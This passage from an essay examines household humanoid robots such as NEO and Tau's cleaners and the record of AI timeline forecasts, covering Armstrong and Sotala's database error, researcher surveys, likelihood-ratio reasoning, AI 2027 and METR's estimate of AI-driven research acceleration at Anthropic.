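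1X says it received 10,000 reservations for its NEO robot in five days, and it aimed to build that many in 2026. Four of the main personal-robot makers of the 1980s sold just under 15,000 machines combined. But reserving a NEO takes only a refundable $200 deposit, so the reservations show that people are curious about the robot, not that they will pay $20,000 for it.

People in San Francisco can already hire humanoid robots to clean their homes. Tau Robotics charges $30 an hour and usually sends two robots (Maxam, 2026, *San Francisco residents can now book humanoid robots for regular home cleaning*). A person at a central location operates each robot and decides when to let it work alone. If the $30 covers both robots, a customer gets two people's attention for less than many human cleaners would charge, so the service seems unlikely to make money until the robots can work without operators.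 CBS News' *Are humanoid robots ready to scrub your kitchen* puts the cost of building each robot at $50,000, the price Engelberger had in mind for his Homebot in 1988. Alexander Koch, who runs Tau, told CBS that the robot can't climb stairs and that humans usually tell it where to vacuum.

Other companies are at an earlier stage or have chosen a narrower task. In June, China Daily's *Robot housekeepers set to enter homes in trial* (2026) described a Wuhan company's plan to lend 100 humanoids to ordinary households starting in the third quarter. Weave Robotics sells a robot that stands in one place and folds laundry. New Atlas reports that even for this task, a remote operator steps in to make sure the last stage of the fold is neat.

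Few humanoids of any kind are doing useful work. Barclays, a bank, estimated that companies deployed 15,000 in 2025, 90 percent of them in industry, which leaves about 1,500 for everything else. The founder of a Chinese maker of robot hands put the number installed that year nearer 20,000, but thought that only a few thousand were really working and that buyers wanted most of the rest for entertainment. *The Humanoid Deployment Ledger* (2026), an investment blog from Nexithon Technologies, quotes him and also reviews the filings of Agility Robotics, whose robots move boxes in warehouses. Agility took in $174,362 and sold no robots in the first half of 2026.

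There are more videos of robots doing housework than measurements of how often they succeed. The winning entry in the 2025 BEHAVIOR Challenge, a contest with 50 household tasks in a realistic simulation, scored 26 percent, including credit for partly finished tasks. In November 2025 the start-up Physical Intelligence reported that its robots could fold laundry in real homes and make espresso, and that practice had roughly halved their failure rate on some of the hardest tasks. These results are a year old, and the field changes quickly.

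Even a success rate that sounds excellent may be too low for a home. Agility reports about 98 percent accuracy for its robots at one warehouse. Suppose a household robot did as well with each of the 30 things on a dinner table, and that its mistakes were independent. It would clear the table without a mistake about 55 percent of the time (0.98³⁰). To do so after 19 dinners out of 20, it would have to handle each item correctly about 99.8 percent of the time. Robots do reach such figures in factories, where parts tend to arrive in the same place each time. Nexithon mentions a Chinese humanoid that finished 2,283 factory tasks in eight hours without an error.

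### Touch, or more data

Most of the companies are betting that robots will learn housework the way language models learned to write, from a huge number of examples. Figure, a Californian company, plans to train its humanoids on videos people take of themselves doing daily tasks. It argues that this will work because the robots' "perspectives and kinematics mirror our own". Tesla has workers wear helmets and backpacks with five cameras while they fold T-shirts. 1X said in January 2026 that a new model allowed NEO to act in "countless scenarios".

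Brooks thinks they are collecting the wrong data. He accepts that learning from examples transformed speech recognition, image labelling and language, but argues that in each case engineers already knew how to capture the right signal. Telephone companies had worked out which parts of a voice a listener needs. Image networks had a structure based on Hubel and Wiesel's findings about the visual cortex. Writing had already broken language into pieces that people could store and read later. Nobody has a comparable way to record, store and replay touch, so a video of a hand leaves out much of the information the person was using to control it.

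His best illustration comes from the laboratory of the Swedish physiologist Roland Johansson. A woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. When she tries again with her fingertips anaesthetised, she fumbles in the box, fails to pick up a match that has fallen on the table, struggles to turn another the right way round, and takes about four times as long.

Brooks also doubts that the robots are learning the right kind of thing. Most of these systems learn a rule that turns the current sensor readings into the next movement. He thinks people instead follow a plan with several stages and use touch to adjust it as they go.

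The best counterargument to Brooks comes from the history of language models. He and other experts were sure that a program couldn't handle language without experience of the world, and they were wrong. The computer scientist Rich Sutton argued in 2019 that general methods with more computing power keep outperforming methods that build in human knowledge. Video may also contain more information about force than it seems to, since it can show a sponge flattening or a bag sagging. Companies can also give robots a sense of touch. Vargas (2026) reports in *Home robots can already walk* that NEO's newer hands have tactile sensors and control over force, although NEO still lacks reliable autonomy.

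The match experiment is also weaker evidence than it looks. The woman eventually lit the match without feeling in her fingertips, and a household robot that took four times as long as a person could still be worth having if it worked while everyone was out. Much housework doesn't require a delicate touch. Brooks quotes his colleague Benjie Holson, who estimates from videos that current robots are accurate to between one and three centimetres. That is accurate enough to fold towels, and the robot can check its grip by looking.

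Teleoperation is a rough test of whether a robot's body or its software falls short. The robots' operators feel very little of what the grippers touch. If they can load a dishwasher anyway, the body is adequate for that job and the software is what needs to improve, much as Moravec believed. If they can't, better software won't help. Stern's operator managed the forks and the sweater, so Brooks probably overstates the need for touch in light chores. For anything heavy, fragile or stuck, the evidence supports him. Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at Berkeley, told Maxam's source, a local television station, that even picking things up off the floor remains a challenge.

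The shortage of training data is a more serious obstacle for the companies. Language models learned from text people wrote for other reasons, while robot makers must pay for most of their examples. The Los Angeles Times' *Silicon Valley's humanoid robots are learning how to do your job* (2026) describes a man who can spend eight hours a day guiding a robot through pouring the same cup of coffee. Selling robots that need remote operators is partly a way around this, because each session in a customer's home also produces training data.

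Koch expects Tau to phase out its operators in 2028 or 2029, while Goldberg told CBS that robots good enough for home cleaning are another decade away. The clearest way to tell who is right would be to track the share of the work that operators still do, but according to Nexithon, no humanoid company publishes that figure. OODAloop's *1X NEO household robot set to launch by the end of 2026* notes that 1X has not even said which chores NEO will do by itself when it reaches customers.

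## Whether past failures count against today's timelines

Koch and Goldberg disagree by seven or eight years about when robots will clean homes by themselves, while forecasters of human-level AI disagree by decades. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind say powerful AI could plausibly exist by 2030, though they are highly uncertain. Many other researchers don't expect it until about the middle of the century.

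Sceptics argue that past failures count against all these dates. Simon, Good and Minsky were wrong, and so was everyone who promised a robot servant for 1990. People have said since the 1950s that AI is about twenty years away. If they say so in every decade, whatever the state of the technology, then another such forecast is weak evidence that AI is near.

One argument against counting past failures is that the record is thin and biased. It consists mostly of predictions from people who were willing to name a year, and it treats many predictions of the same machine as separate failures. In the past few years, most forecasters have also underestimated AI progress.

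### A database of 95 timelines

The sceptic's best-known numbers come from *How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012), which used an earlier version of the collection behind Muehlhauser's 65 forecasts. That version held 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, 95 of which gave a date for human-level AI.

Armstrong reduced each forecast to a single year to compare them. He took the midpoint if a forecaster gave a range, and the year itself if a forecaster gave it a 50 percent chance. Phrases like "within thirty years" required judgment because they could mean a range or a deadline.

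The predicted dates varied widely, and forecasts often differed by fifty years. But 34 of the 95 forecasts, or 36 percent, gave a date 16 to 25 years away, including Good's 1962 forecast of a machine by 1978. A common explanation is that a forecaster who says "twenty years" can claim to be working on something important, and will probably have retired before anyone can call the forecast wrong.

The joke that AI is always twenty years away overstates the pattern, since nearly two-thirds of the forecasts were for a different length of time. People also like round numbers, so some forecasters would have chosen twenty years without thinking about their careers.

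Armstrong and Sotala tested another joke, the "Maes-Garreau law", which holds that experts predict AI will arrive near the end of their own lives, in time to save them from death. They could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy for 55 predictions. Only 12 of these gave a date within five years of the forecaster's expected death, so they concluded that the law was false.

Armstrong and Sotala also expected bad forecasts because people develop good judgment when they find out quickly and clearly whether they were right. Weather forecasters find out the next day, but nobody who has predicted human-level AI has seen it arrive. Fifteen of the predictions had already failed by 2012. The time between making a prediction and the date it gave for AI followed much the same pattern in those fifteen as in the rest, so Armstrong and Sotala suspected that newer forecasters were repeating the old mistakes.

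### The misread column

Their most damaging claim was that experts' forecasts looked just like everybody else's, but Katja Grace, who runs the research project AI Impacts, showed that it rested on a spreadsheet mistake. If the claim were true, there would be little point in asking AI researchers about timelines.

Grace (2016) points out in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* that the published data has no column recording who was an expert, but does have one recording how each person reached the prediction, with entries such as "causal model", "outside view" and "expert authority". The "expert authority" label seems to cover both experts who gave a hunch without reasons and non-experts who relied on what experts had told them. Exactly 62 predictions have that label, and Armstrong and Sotala reported 62 experts and counted the other 33 as non-experts. Sotala thought they had probably mistaken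 the label for a record of who was an expert, and both men accept that the finding was an error.

As a result, several people were on both sides of the comparison, including Good, Moravec and Rodney Brooks. Marcus Hutter, a leading theorist of general AI, counted as a non-expert, while Brad Darrach, the *Life* journalist who published a quotation that Minsky denied, counted as an expert. Grace noticed only about ten obvious mistakes in sorting the 95, but thought the categories were too muddled to show much about expertise.

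Armstrong also sorted the predictions by the forecaster's occupation, though the groups were small. Among people working on general AI, 54 percent of predictions were 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 47 percent for futurists, 27 percent for other AI researchers and 13 percent for everyone else. Half of the predictions in the last group were more than 75 years ahead. People who try to build general AI may be more hopeful because they know more about it, or they may have chosen the work because they already thought success was close.

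Even with the right column, the comparison could not have shown that experts lack skill, because it measured whether the two groups gave similar dates, not whether either group was accurate. If the public takes its dates from experts, the two groups will agree however good the experts are.

Grace didn't have time to redo the analysis with people classified correctly, so the database doesn't show whether experts forecast better. Copies of the 2012 paper still have the original claim in the abstract, so anyone who cites it without knowing about the correction will repeat a finding that Armstrong and Sotala no longer defend.

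### Fifteen forecasts of one machine

The correction still leaves fifteen failed forecasts of human-level AI, but they all failed for the same reason, which is that nobody had built it. The record is therefore less bad than none out of fifteen sounds. If fifteen people on a railway platform each guess the minute when the next train will come, a single late train can make all of them wrong.

A prediction of when a machine will first be built cannot come true until the machine exists. Until then, every prediction whose date has passed will have failed, even if the machine is only a year away. In 1902, everyone who had predicted a powered aeroplane for an earlier year had been wrong, and the Wright brothers flew one in 1903.

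The failures are still a reason to distrust the forecasters' confidence. Minsky wrote in 1967 that he was convinced of his forecast, and he was wrong by decades. An expert's feeling that a breakthrough is near is therefore very weak evidence unless measurements support it. The same applies to the robot makers, who felt sure they only had to put existing parts together.

### How researchers' dates for particular tasks turned out

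Surveys avoid some of the bias in a list of published forecasts because they also include researchers who would never have published a date. They can cover smaller achievements too, whose predicted dates arrive much sooner than those for human-level AI.

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports a 2016 survey of AI researchers and discusses whether they can forecast at all. A long study had found that political experts' forecasts were less accurate than crude extrapolation. But progress in fields like computer hardware had been remarkably regular, and the average of many guesses is usually more accurate than a single guess. The survey also covered some tasks that researchers expected AI to do within ten years, so that later readers could check the forecasts.

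Those ten years have now passed. Researchers had expected a robot to fold laundry as well and as fast as a clothes-shop worker by about 2022. They expected machines to outdo people at translating languages by 2024 and at writing high-school essays by 2026. Language models could write a good school essay by about 2023, three years early, and the translation forecast was roughly right. But at the end of 2026, Weave's laundry robot still needs help from a remote operator.

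Researchers wrongly expected machines to fold a shirt several years before they could write an essay, although *Mind Children* had been in print for 28 years and Moravec's paradox was well known. They may have reasoned that laundry was one narrow job while an essay could be about anything. This would have made sense if engineers had to program each subject separately, but language models learned them all from text.

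The later surveys erred in the same direction as the essay, and by more. Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues report in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* that researchers surveyed in 2023 gave at least an even chance that AI would be able to build a website that processes payments by 2028. AI systems now often finish programming jobs of that size. In December 2024, more than 1,000 researchers estimated when AI would solve an unsolved mathematical problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous questions that each carry a million-dollar prize. Their median answer was about 2054, according to Todd (2026) in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, some 28 years early, though nobody had formally validated the result when he wrote in October. By then AI had also solved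 hundreds of other important open problems.

The same experts were too optimistic about robotic hands and far too pessimistic about language and mathematics, so an average of their errors would be meaningless.

### The newest dates for human-level AI

The surveys also cover human-level AI, defined as machines that outperform people at every task without help. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) compares surveys from 2016 and 2019, using the same method for both. Researchers gave human-level AI an even chance of arriving by 2058 in the first survey and by 2060 in the second. The date was still 2060 in 2022, but Sandkühler and colleagues report that it fell to 2047 in an October 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers.

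This history doesn't fit the joke very well. In 2016 and 2019, researchers predicted about forty years, not twenty. They reached the 16-to-25-year band only in 2023, at 24 years. A sceptic could say they have now fallen into the old habit, but habit would not explain why the predicted date stayed put for six years and then moved 13 years earlier in a single year. ChatGPT and GPT-4 both came out between the last two surveys, so researchers had new evidence to respond to. Still, the date could presumably move back just as far.

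There are other reasons not to take 2047 literally. The researchers also estimated that it would be possible to fully automate every occupation by 2116. A machine that beats people at every task ought to be able to do every job, yet the two dates are 69 years apart. Sarma and colleagues explain that full automation also requires companies to put the machines to work, but the gap seems long for that. They add that different wording can move the answer to the same question by ten to fifteen years. In an analysis of the 2019 survey that controlled for researchers' backgrounds and the survey's design, the framing of the question was the only significant predictor of how long they expected to wait.

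Even the published median depends partly on the analyst's choices. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, explains that each researcher gives only three pairs of years and probabilities. The analyst then fits a smooth curve to each researcher's answers and combines the curves, and there is more than one reasonable way to do each step.

The most recent figures come from a Forecasting Research Institute panel that answers new questions every month. Its members are AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters, who have an excellent record of predicting world events. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives their answers from April and May. The median expert saw an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. Assuming that happens,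 the median expert expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047, and the experts gave a 25 percent chance that it happens by 2039. Without that assumption, the experts' forecasts imply roughly a 20 percent chance of AGI by 2039 (80 percent times 25 percent) and a 40 percent chance by 2050 (80 percent times 50 percent).

Unlike the researchers' definition of AGI, the panel's requires no physical work, which matters when comparing its timelines with past predictions about robots. The panel's AGI has to outperform a professional in the top tenth of every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 percent of the useful desk work in that job, for no more than five times what a person would cost. Shah and colleagues also leave physical tasks out of their definition.

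If human-level AI has to do every task, its arrival date depends on the skill that takes longest to develop. Solving a Millennium Prize problem decades early wouldn't make it arrive sooner if machines still couldn't clear a table. Under the panel's definition, the ability to clear a table is irrelevant, and so is most of what went wrong for the robot makers of the 1980s.

### Scoring the forecasts of the past two years

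Forecasts of AI progress on desk work have mostly been too slow. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median expert on the same panel gave AI a 60 percent chance of solving, or substantially helping to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. If the September result holds up, AI did so less than a year after that forecast was published. The paper also notes that the panel's forecasts fell far short of what the heads of AI companies were warning about.

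In a survey that opened on April 20, 2026, the panel forecast the length of the software tasks AI would be able to complete by the end of the year. The research group METR measures a task's length by the time a human expert needs for it, and requires the AI to succeed 80 percent of the time. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and the experts' median forecast for December was 3.4 hours. On May 8, while the survey was still open, METR published a figure of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

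In October 2026, Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI who takes part in the panel, reviewed 18 months of forecasts, including his own. He found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts had also underestimated it, but by less, and only the heads of AI companies had mostly been too optimistic.

| What forecasters had to predict | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
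| Score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd, higher than most) | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd, higher than average) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of software task AI completes 80% of the time | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in spring 2026 |
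| Share of work tasks that people do with help from AI | 4% by the end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026, by Todd's count |

Todd gives two reasons for his own errors. AI progress had sped up in 2024, and early in 2025 nobody could tell whether the faster pace would last, so he often chose a figure halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misjudged how test scores rise. They follow a curve on which going from 2 to 4 percent is as big a step as going from 10 to 20 percent, so a model with a very low score may be only a few steps from a high one.

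This is good evidence that informed people recently expected too little, but it has limits. Todd argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, so the results suit his case. AI companies also work hard to raise their scores on well-known tests, and Sarma and colleagues note that leading tests often stop being useful within two years because models get nearly everything right. The five results aren't independent either, since most of them probably reflect one surprise, the faster pace since 2024, just as the fifteen old failures reflect one missing machine. Most forecasters also correctly expected no large effect on employment or economic growth by now, and those effects matter more to most people than test scores.

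At least one recent forecast has been too fast rather than too slow. In April 2025, Kokotajlo and others published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI improves so quickly that it far surpasses people within about three years. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that the measurable parts had advanced at about 65 percent of the predicted pace. By July 2026 their preliminary figure was 75 percent. At those rates, what the scenario expected in a year takes 16 to 18 months. Engelberger's error was much larger. He promised a household servant for 1991, and buyers still do not have one 35 years later.

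The people who get the most press coverage have a worse record. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks what it considers the loudest public predictions about AI. Of the five it had settled by September, only one came true, a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025. The failures include Geoffrey Hinton's forecast that AI would soon make radiologists obsolete and Elon Musk's that it would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. The sample is tiny, and the site picks predictions because they are loud. But the result is compatible with Todd's finding, since he also thinks company leaders were too optimistic. He estimates that what they expected in six months took six to 18 months. A forecast that misses its deadline by a year can still be much closer than one that allowed three decades.

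Forecasters who expect human-level AI early have also done fairly well in the short run. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* examines a survey in which half the participants expected human-level AI by 2030. Their median forecasts for 2025 were about right on most of the tests related to AI research. In mathematics, AI improved faster than some forecasts. *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far* reports that OpenAI's o3 model had scored 24 percent on FrontierMath by the end of 2024. People who answered before that result came out had given a lower median forecast for the end of 2025, while those who answered afterwards gave much higher figures. None of this shows that human-level AI will arrive by 2030, because people can predict next year's test scores by extending the current trend, but nobody knows how far the trend would have to continue to reach human-level AI.

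### What one more forecast is worth

Suppose you start with the 20 percent chance of AGI by 2039 that the panel's answers imply, and then a well-known researcher announces that AGI will certainly arrive by then. How much you should change your estimate depends on how much more likely the researcher was to say this if AGI will arrive by 2039 than if it won't.

Suppose there are 100 equally likely futures, and AGI arrives by 2039 in 20 of them. Suppose also that the researcher makes the announcement in 60 percent of those 20 futures, which is 12, and in 30 percent of the other 80, which is 24. Once you have heard the announcement, only those 36 futures remain possible. AGI arrives by 2039 in 12 of them, so the chance has risen from 20 to 33 percent.

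The same calculation is shorter with odds, meaning the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the forecast if AGI is near ÷ chance of the forecast if it isn't)

= (20 ÷ 80) × 2 = 1/2, or one chance in three.

Now suppose the researcher would make the announcement in 60 percent of futures whether or not AGI arrives. It then occurs in 12 of the 20 futures where AGI arrives and 48 of the 80 where it doesn't. AGI arrives in 12 of those 60 futures, so its probability is still 20 percent after the announcement.

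The strongest form of the sceptic's argument is that people predict AI within twenty years in every decade, whether or not it is close. If so, the likelihood ratio is one, which means the forecast is not evidence either way and the probability stays at 20 percent. To lower it, the sceptic would have to show that people are less likely to predict AI when it really is near, and nothing in the history of the subject suggests that.

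The ratio also varies with the forecaster. Engelberger was trying to sell a robot and would probably have promised it for 1991 however the work was going, so his promise deserved a ratio close to 1. If a researcher expected AGI in 2060 and changed the date after seeing a particular result, the new forecast deserves a higher ratio, because the result might have gone the other way.

Several forecasts are stronger evidence than one only if the forecasters reached them separately. One forecast with a likelihood ratio of two would raise the chance from 20 to 33 percent, two independent ones would raise it to 50, and three would raise it to 67. If the second and third forecasters got their view from the first one's article, the chance should stay at 33. AI researchers read the same papers and talk to each other often, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

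### Choosing the past cases

The calculation's starting figure, 20 percent, came from the same kind of people whose judgment is in question. Someone who distrusts them could start instead from how often similar forecasts have come true. That rate depends heavily on the reference class, the set of past forecasts chosen for comparison.

A rule of thumb from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace estimates the probability of success as the number of past successes plus one, divided by the number of past cases plus two. The additions keep a short run of failures from producing a probability of zero.

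| Past cases | Came true on time | Chance for the next one |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts of human-level AI whose date had passed by 2012 | 0 of 15 | 6% |
| Forecasts of household robots for 1988, 1990, 1991, 2000, 2010 and 2013 | 0 of 6 | 13% |
| Loud public predictions settled by AI Forecast Ledger | 1 of 5 | 29% |
| The five recent forecasts in Todd's review | 5 of 5 | 86% |

The arithmetic is the same in every row, but the results range from 6 to 86 percent. Laplace's rule also treats each case as a separate trial, which makes the estimates in the first two rows too low and the one in the last row too high. Weighting the first and last rows equally gives 46 percent, but that figure depends entirely on the choice of weights.

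Past cases can also be used to argue against the sceptics, who often speak as if such cases must support their conclusion. Armstrong and Sotala describe one such argument, made by the inventor Ray Kurzweil. He noticed that many measures of computing, from the number of transistors on a chip to the price of a pixel, had improved exponentially for decades. He put AI in the same category and concluded that it would also improve exponentially.

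A better way to choose is to ask why the old forecasts failed and whether the new one faces the same obstacle. The household robots failed because they couldn't handle objects reliably. Koch's hope of doing without operators depends on solving that problem, so the second row is a reasonable starting point for it. The founders' forecasts, in the first row, were written when computers were at least a million times too slow by any of the estimates of the brain's power, and no program could hold a conversation. Neither is true today, so the first row is a poor match for a forecast about desk work.

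The sceptic can fairly reply that people always have a reason why this time is different. In 1983 the reasons were the microprocessor and the expert system. But people could check those reasons even then, by asking what the machines could do. Visitors to the robot congress in Albuquerque asked, and the answer was very little, whereas today's language models can do many things.

The last row isn't a good match for AGI either. All five forecasts covered only the next year or two, and four were about something already rising steadily. The year 2039 is 13 years away, and AGI requires a machine to be good at nearly everything in every office job, including whatever turns out to be hardest. Researchers misjudged what would be hardest in 2016, when they predicted that machines would fold laundry before they could write essays, and they may be wrong again.

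## How to examine a confident forecast

AI forecasts look nearly worthless or fairly good depending on which past cases you count, so it also helps to examine what a particular forecast claims and how the forecaster arrived at it. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) describes several ways to do this, building on the 2012 paper that analysed 95 timelines. It repeats that paper's mistaken comparison of experts with non-experts, but its methods don't depend on that comparison.

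### Working out what the claim is

Armstrong and colleagues start by restating a forecast so that events could prove it wrong. If somebody predicts an "Omega point" in 2040, the reader has to work out what would count as one. Some claims need more rewriting. The philosopher John Lucas argued in 1961 that AI is impossible, because any consistent formal system above a certain complexity contains a true statement that it can't prove, while a person can see that the statement is true. It isn't clear what a machine could do to refute this, so Armstrong and colleagues extract a weaker prediction that engineers could check, that advanced AI will have trouble with self-reference.

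It is easy to cheat when rewording a claim. Armstrong and Sotala mention Schopenhauer's tricks for winning arguments, which include exaggerating an opponent's claim to make it easier to attack and narrowing your own to make it easier to defend. They recommend testing the most reasonable version of a claim, whoever made it.

The next step is to find the assumptions the forecaster left unstated. Lucas assumed that a real computer program behaves like a formal system that instantly knows everything its rules imply, which is true of neither programs nor people. Once the assumption is stated, both sides can see what they disagree about. Armstrong and Sotala warn against continuing to add assumptions until the forecast becomes a "hundred page mess" of special cases.

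A trend on a graph is harder to question because it comes with no reasons. Armstrong and colleagues suggest imagining that history had gone slightly differently, then asking whether the trend would still hold. Robin Hanson used the timing of earlier revolutions, such as farming and industry, to predict when the next one would come. If coal had been scarce in Europe, industry might have started much later, and the same method would have given a different date. Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, passes this test more easily, although it may depend on a free market.

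### Calculation or authority

Armstrong and colleagues trust a forecast more if it comes from a model that other people can check. Experts tend to judge badly when they get little feedback, and they can often do better by designing a simple formula and using it to make the prediction. But most models rely on somebody's judgment at some point. Anyone could check Moravec's arithmetic, but readers had to take his word that a computer as powerful as the brain would be enough for human-level AI.

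They also distinguish "grind", which is work that money and effort will reliably finish, from "insight", which requires an idea nobody has had yet. Grind is much easier to schedule. Their 2014 example of a problem whose solution nobody could date was the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers. AI has since solved many open problems in mathematics, so perhaps computing power can now produce some kinds of insight. But researchers' forecasts for the hardest of these problems appear to have been wrong by decades, which supports the point that the timing of insight is hard to predict.

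Fame can make a weak argument sound better than it is. When someone makes a claim outside their own field, Armstrong and colleagues suggest imagining that the Archbishop of Canterbury or the Unabomber had made it, and checking whether it seems less convincing.

None of this guarantees the right answer. They write that the Dartmouth proposal of 1955 should, by every reasonable test, have been more reliable than the criticisms of Hubert Dreyfus, who had no background in AI, but Dreyfus turned out to be right about much more.

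### Four questions from the 1980s

Another check is to work out the growth rate that a forecast's date implies. Cabet's forecast required the number of household robots to more than triple every year.

Another is to count the separate abilities that have to be ready by the date. Suppose a household robot needs five, and each has an 80 percent chance of being ready in time. If they are independent, the chance that all five will be ready is

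0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.33, or 33 percent.

A forecaster who feels fairly sure that each ability will be achieved should therefore expect the robot not to arrive. For the robot to have an 80 percent chance of arriving, each ability would need a chance of about 96 percent.

But abilities are rarely independent, because one advance may help with several. Suppose robotics research is equally likely to go well or badly, and each ability has a 95 percent chance if it goes well and a 65 percent chance if it goes badly. Each ability still has an 80 percent chance overall, but the chance of getting all five rises to 44 percent. If the abilities always succeeded or failed together, that chance would be 80 percent. So it matters a great deal whether one method, such as training on enormous numbers of examples, can supply all five.

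Detailed scenarios have the same weakness as long lists of abilities. Eli Lifland, who helped write *AI 2027*, acknowledged in an AXRP interview, *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), that vague statements are more likely to be true, but said that detailed ones give people specific hypotheses to consider. A scenario can get many details wrong and still be right about the date.

It also helps to check whether a forecast treats a demonstration as evidence of reliable use. The robot waiters in Pasadena could find a table, but they stopped when anyone crossed in front of them. Judging whether a technology is ready requires its success rate over many ordinary attempts, since a single success shows only that the task is possible.

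Finally, it helps to ask who gains if people believe the forecast. A motive makes a claim weaker evidence by itself, as with Engelberger's promises, though it doesn't make the claim false. A statement that goes against the speaker's interest deserves extra weight.

### A superhuman AI researcher in 2027

Some of the earliest dates for general AI come from the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 10, 2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" at some point in 2027. They also give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will exist before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development by much.

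Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues later added a note to *AI 2027* (2025) explaining that 2027 had been their single most likely year and that their medians were somewhat later.

The forecast about white-collar work would be fairly easy to check. The one about researchers would not be, because the group defines the milestone by a choice that no company will face. A company reaches it when it would rather dismiss all its human researchers and rely on AI than employ the world's best human researchers without any AI. Outsiders could only guess which it would choose. The condition about a slowdown also makes the forecast hard to judge, because people could argue in 2028 about whether a pause of a few months was enough to excuse a miss. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz adds in *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026) that people who discuss timelines are often waiting for different events, from the first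 AI with a given ability to the point at which people can no longer change the outcome.

The group does publish its calculations. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project described a simple model for an earlier milestone, the "automated coder", at which a company would sooner lose its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code. The model starts with how much faster AI makes programmers today. A speed-up of 2 means they work twice as fast, so the extra speed is 1. The model assumes that the extra speed doubles at a steady rate until the total speed-up reaches 20:

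months to wait = doubling time × log₂(19 ÷ present extra speed).

Kokotajlo's best guesses were a present speed-up of 2 and a doubling time of five months, which give a wait of about 21 months. The table shows how the date changes if one of those guesses is wrong.

| Speed-up in August 2026 | Doubling time of the extra speed | Date of the automated coder |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.5 months | November 2027 |
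| 2 | 5 months | May 2028 |
| 2 | 10 months | March 2030 |
| 1.04 | 5 months | April 2030 |

The figure of 1.04 is roughly Kokotajlo's lower limit. The doubling time is at least as uncertain, because it comes largely from surveys in which Anthropic employees estimated how much AI sped up their own coding. Their estimates were 1.25 in September 2025 and 4 the next spring. But the first number was a median from people chosen for their heavy use of the company's coding tool, and the second was a different kind of average, so part of the rise may reflect the change in method. Kokotajlo allowed for some exaggeration by using lower numbers.

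He was struck that two other methods "independently" gave nearly the same date, but he had guessed the inputs to all three, so they were less independent than he suggested. The group admits that its members may have been unconsciously biased towards inputs that confirmed their existing views. One of them, Brendan Halstead, thought the full model's forecast was overconfident and lowered its 70 percent chance of an automated coder by January 2030 to 60 percent. Readers can see all this and redo the calculations, which is a great advantage over Kato's mental ages for robots, which nobody could recalculate.

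### How much AI speeds up AI research

Short timelines like these depend on a feedback loop in which AI helps build better AI, which then helps even more. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish member of the group, gave an even chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. The group's views changed most in response to a study of Anthropic by METR, which also measures the length of software tasks that AI can complete.

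Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data. METR took no payment, apart from free use of Anthropic's models. It concluded that since October 2025 the company had probably been improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as in the previous year and a half. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times. It guessed that AI caused perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration.

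In the main measurement, growth on Anthropic's version of an index combining many tests was 1.9 times as fast as before. Other reasonable methods gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and the figure was 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) summarised the finding as the company developing its AI around twice as quickly as a year ago, but left out that the finding applied only to well-specified tasks. AI learns those tasks most easily, and much research consists of deciding what the task should be.

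Outsiders can't check much of the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR adds that much of it was open to more than one interpretation. So the public has to rely partly on METR's authority, although METR doesn't sell the models.

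Lifland and colleagues take METR's figures to mean that AI alone has made progress 1.7 times as fast as before. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model gave a speed-up that large by November less than a 4 percent chance. They mostly think the model was wrong, rather than that the measurement is too high. That is reasonable, but at METR's lower figure of 1.3, the speed-up due to AI would be only about 1.2. Their new methods give dates from February 2027 to mid-2028. Nearly all of these methods use data about Anthropic, so they could all be wrong for the same reason.

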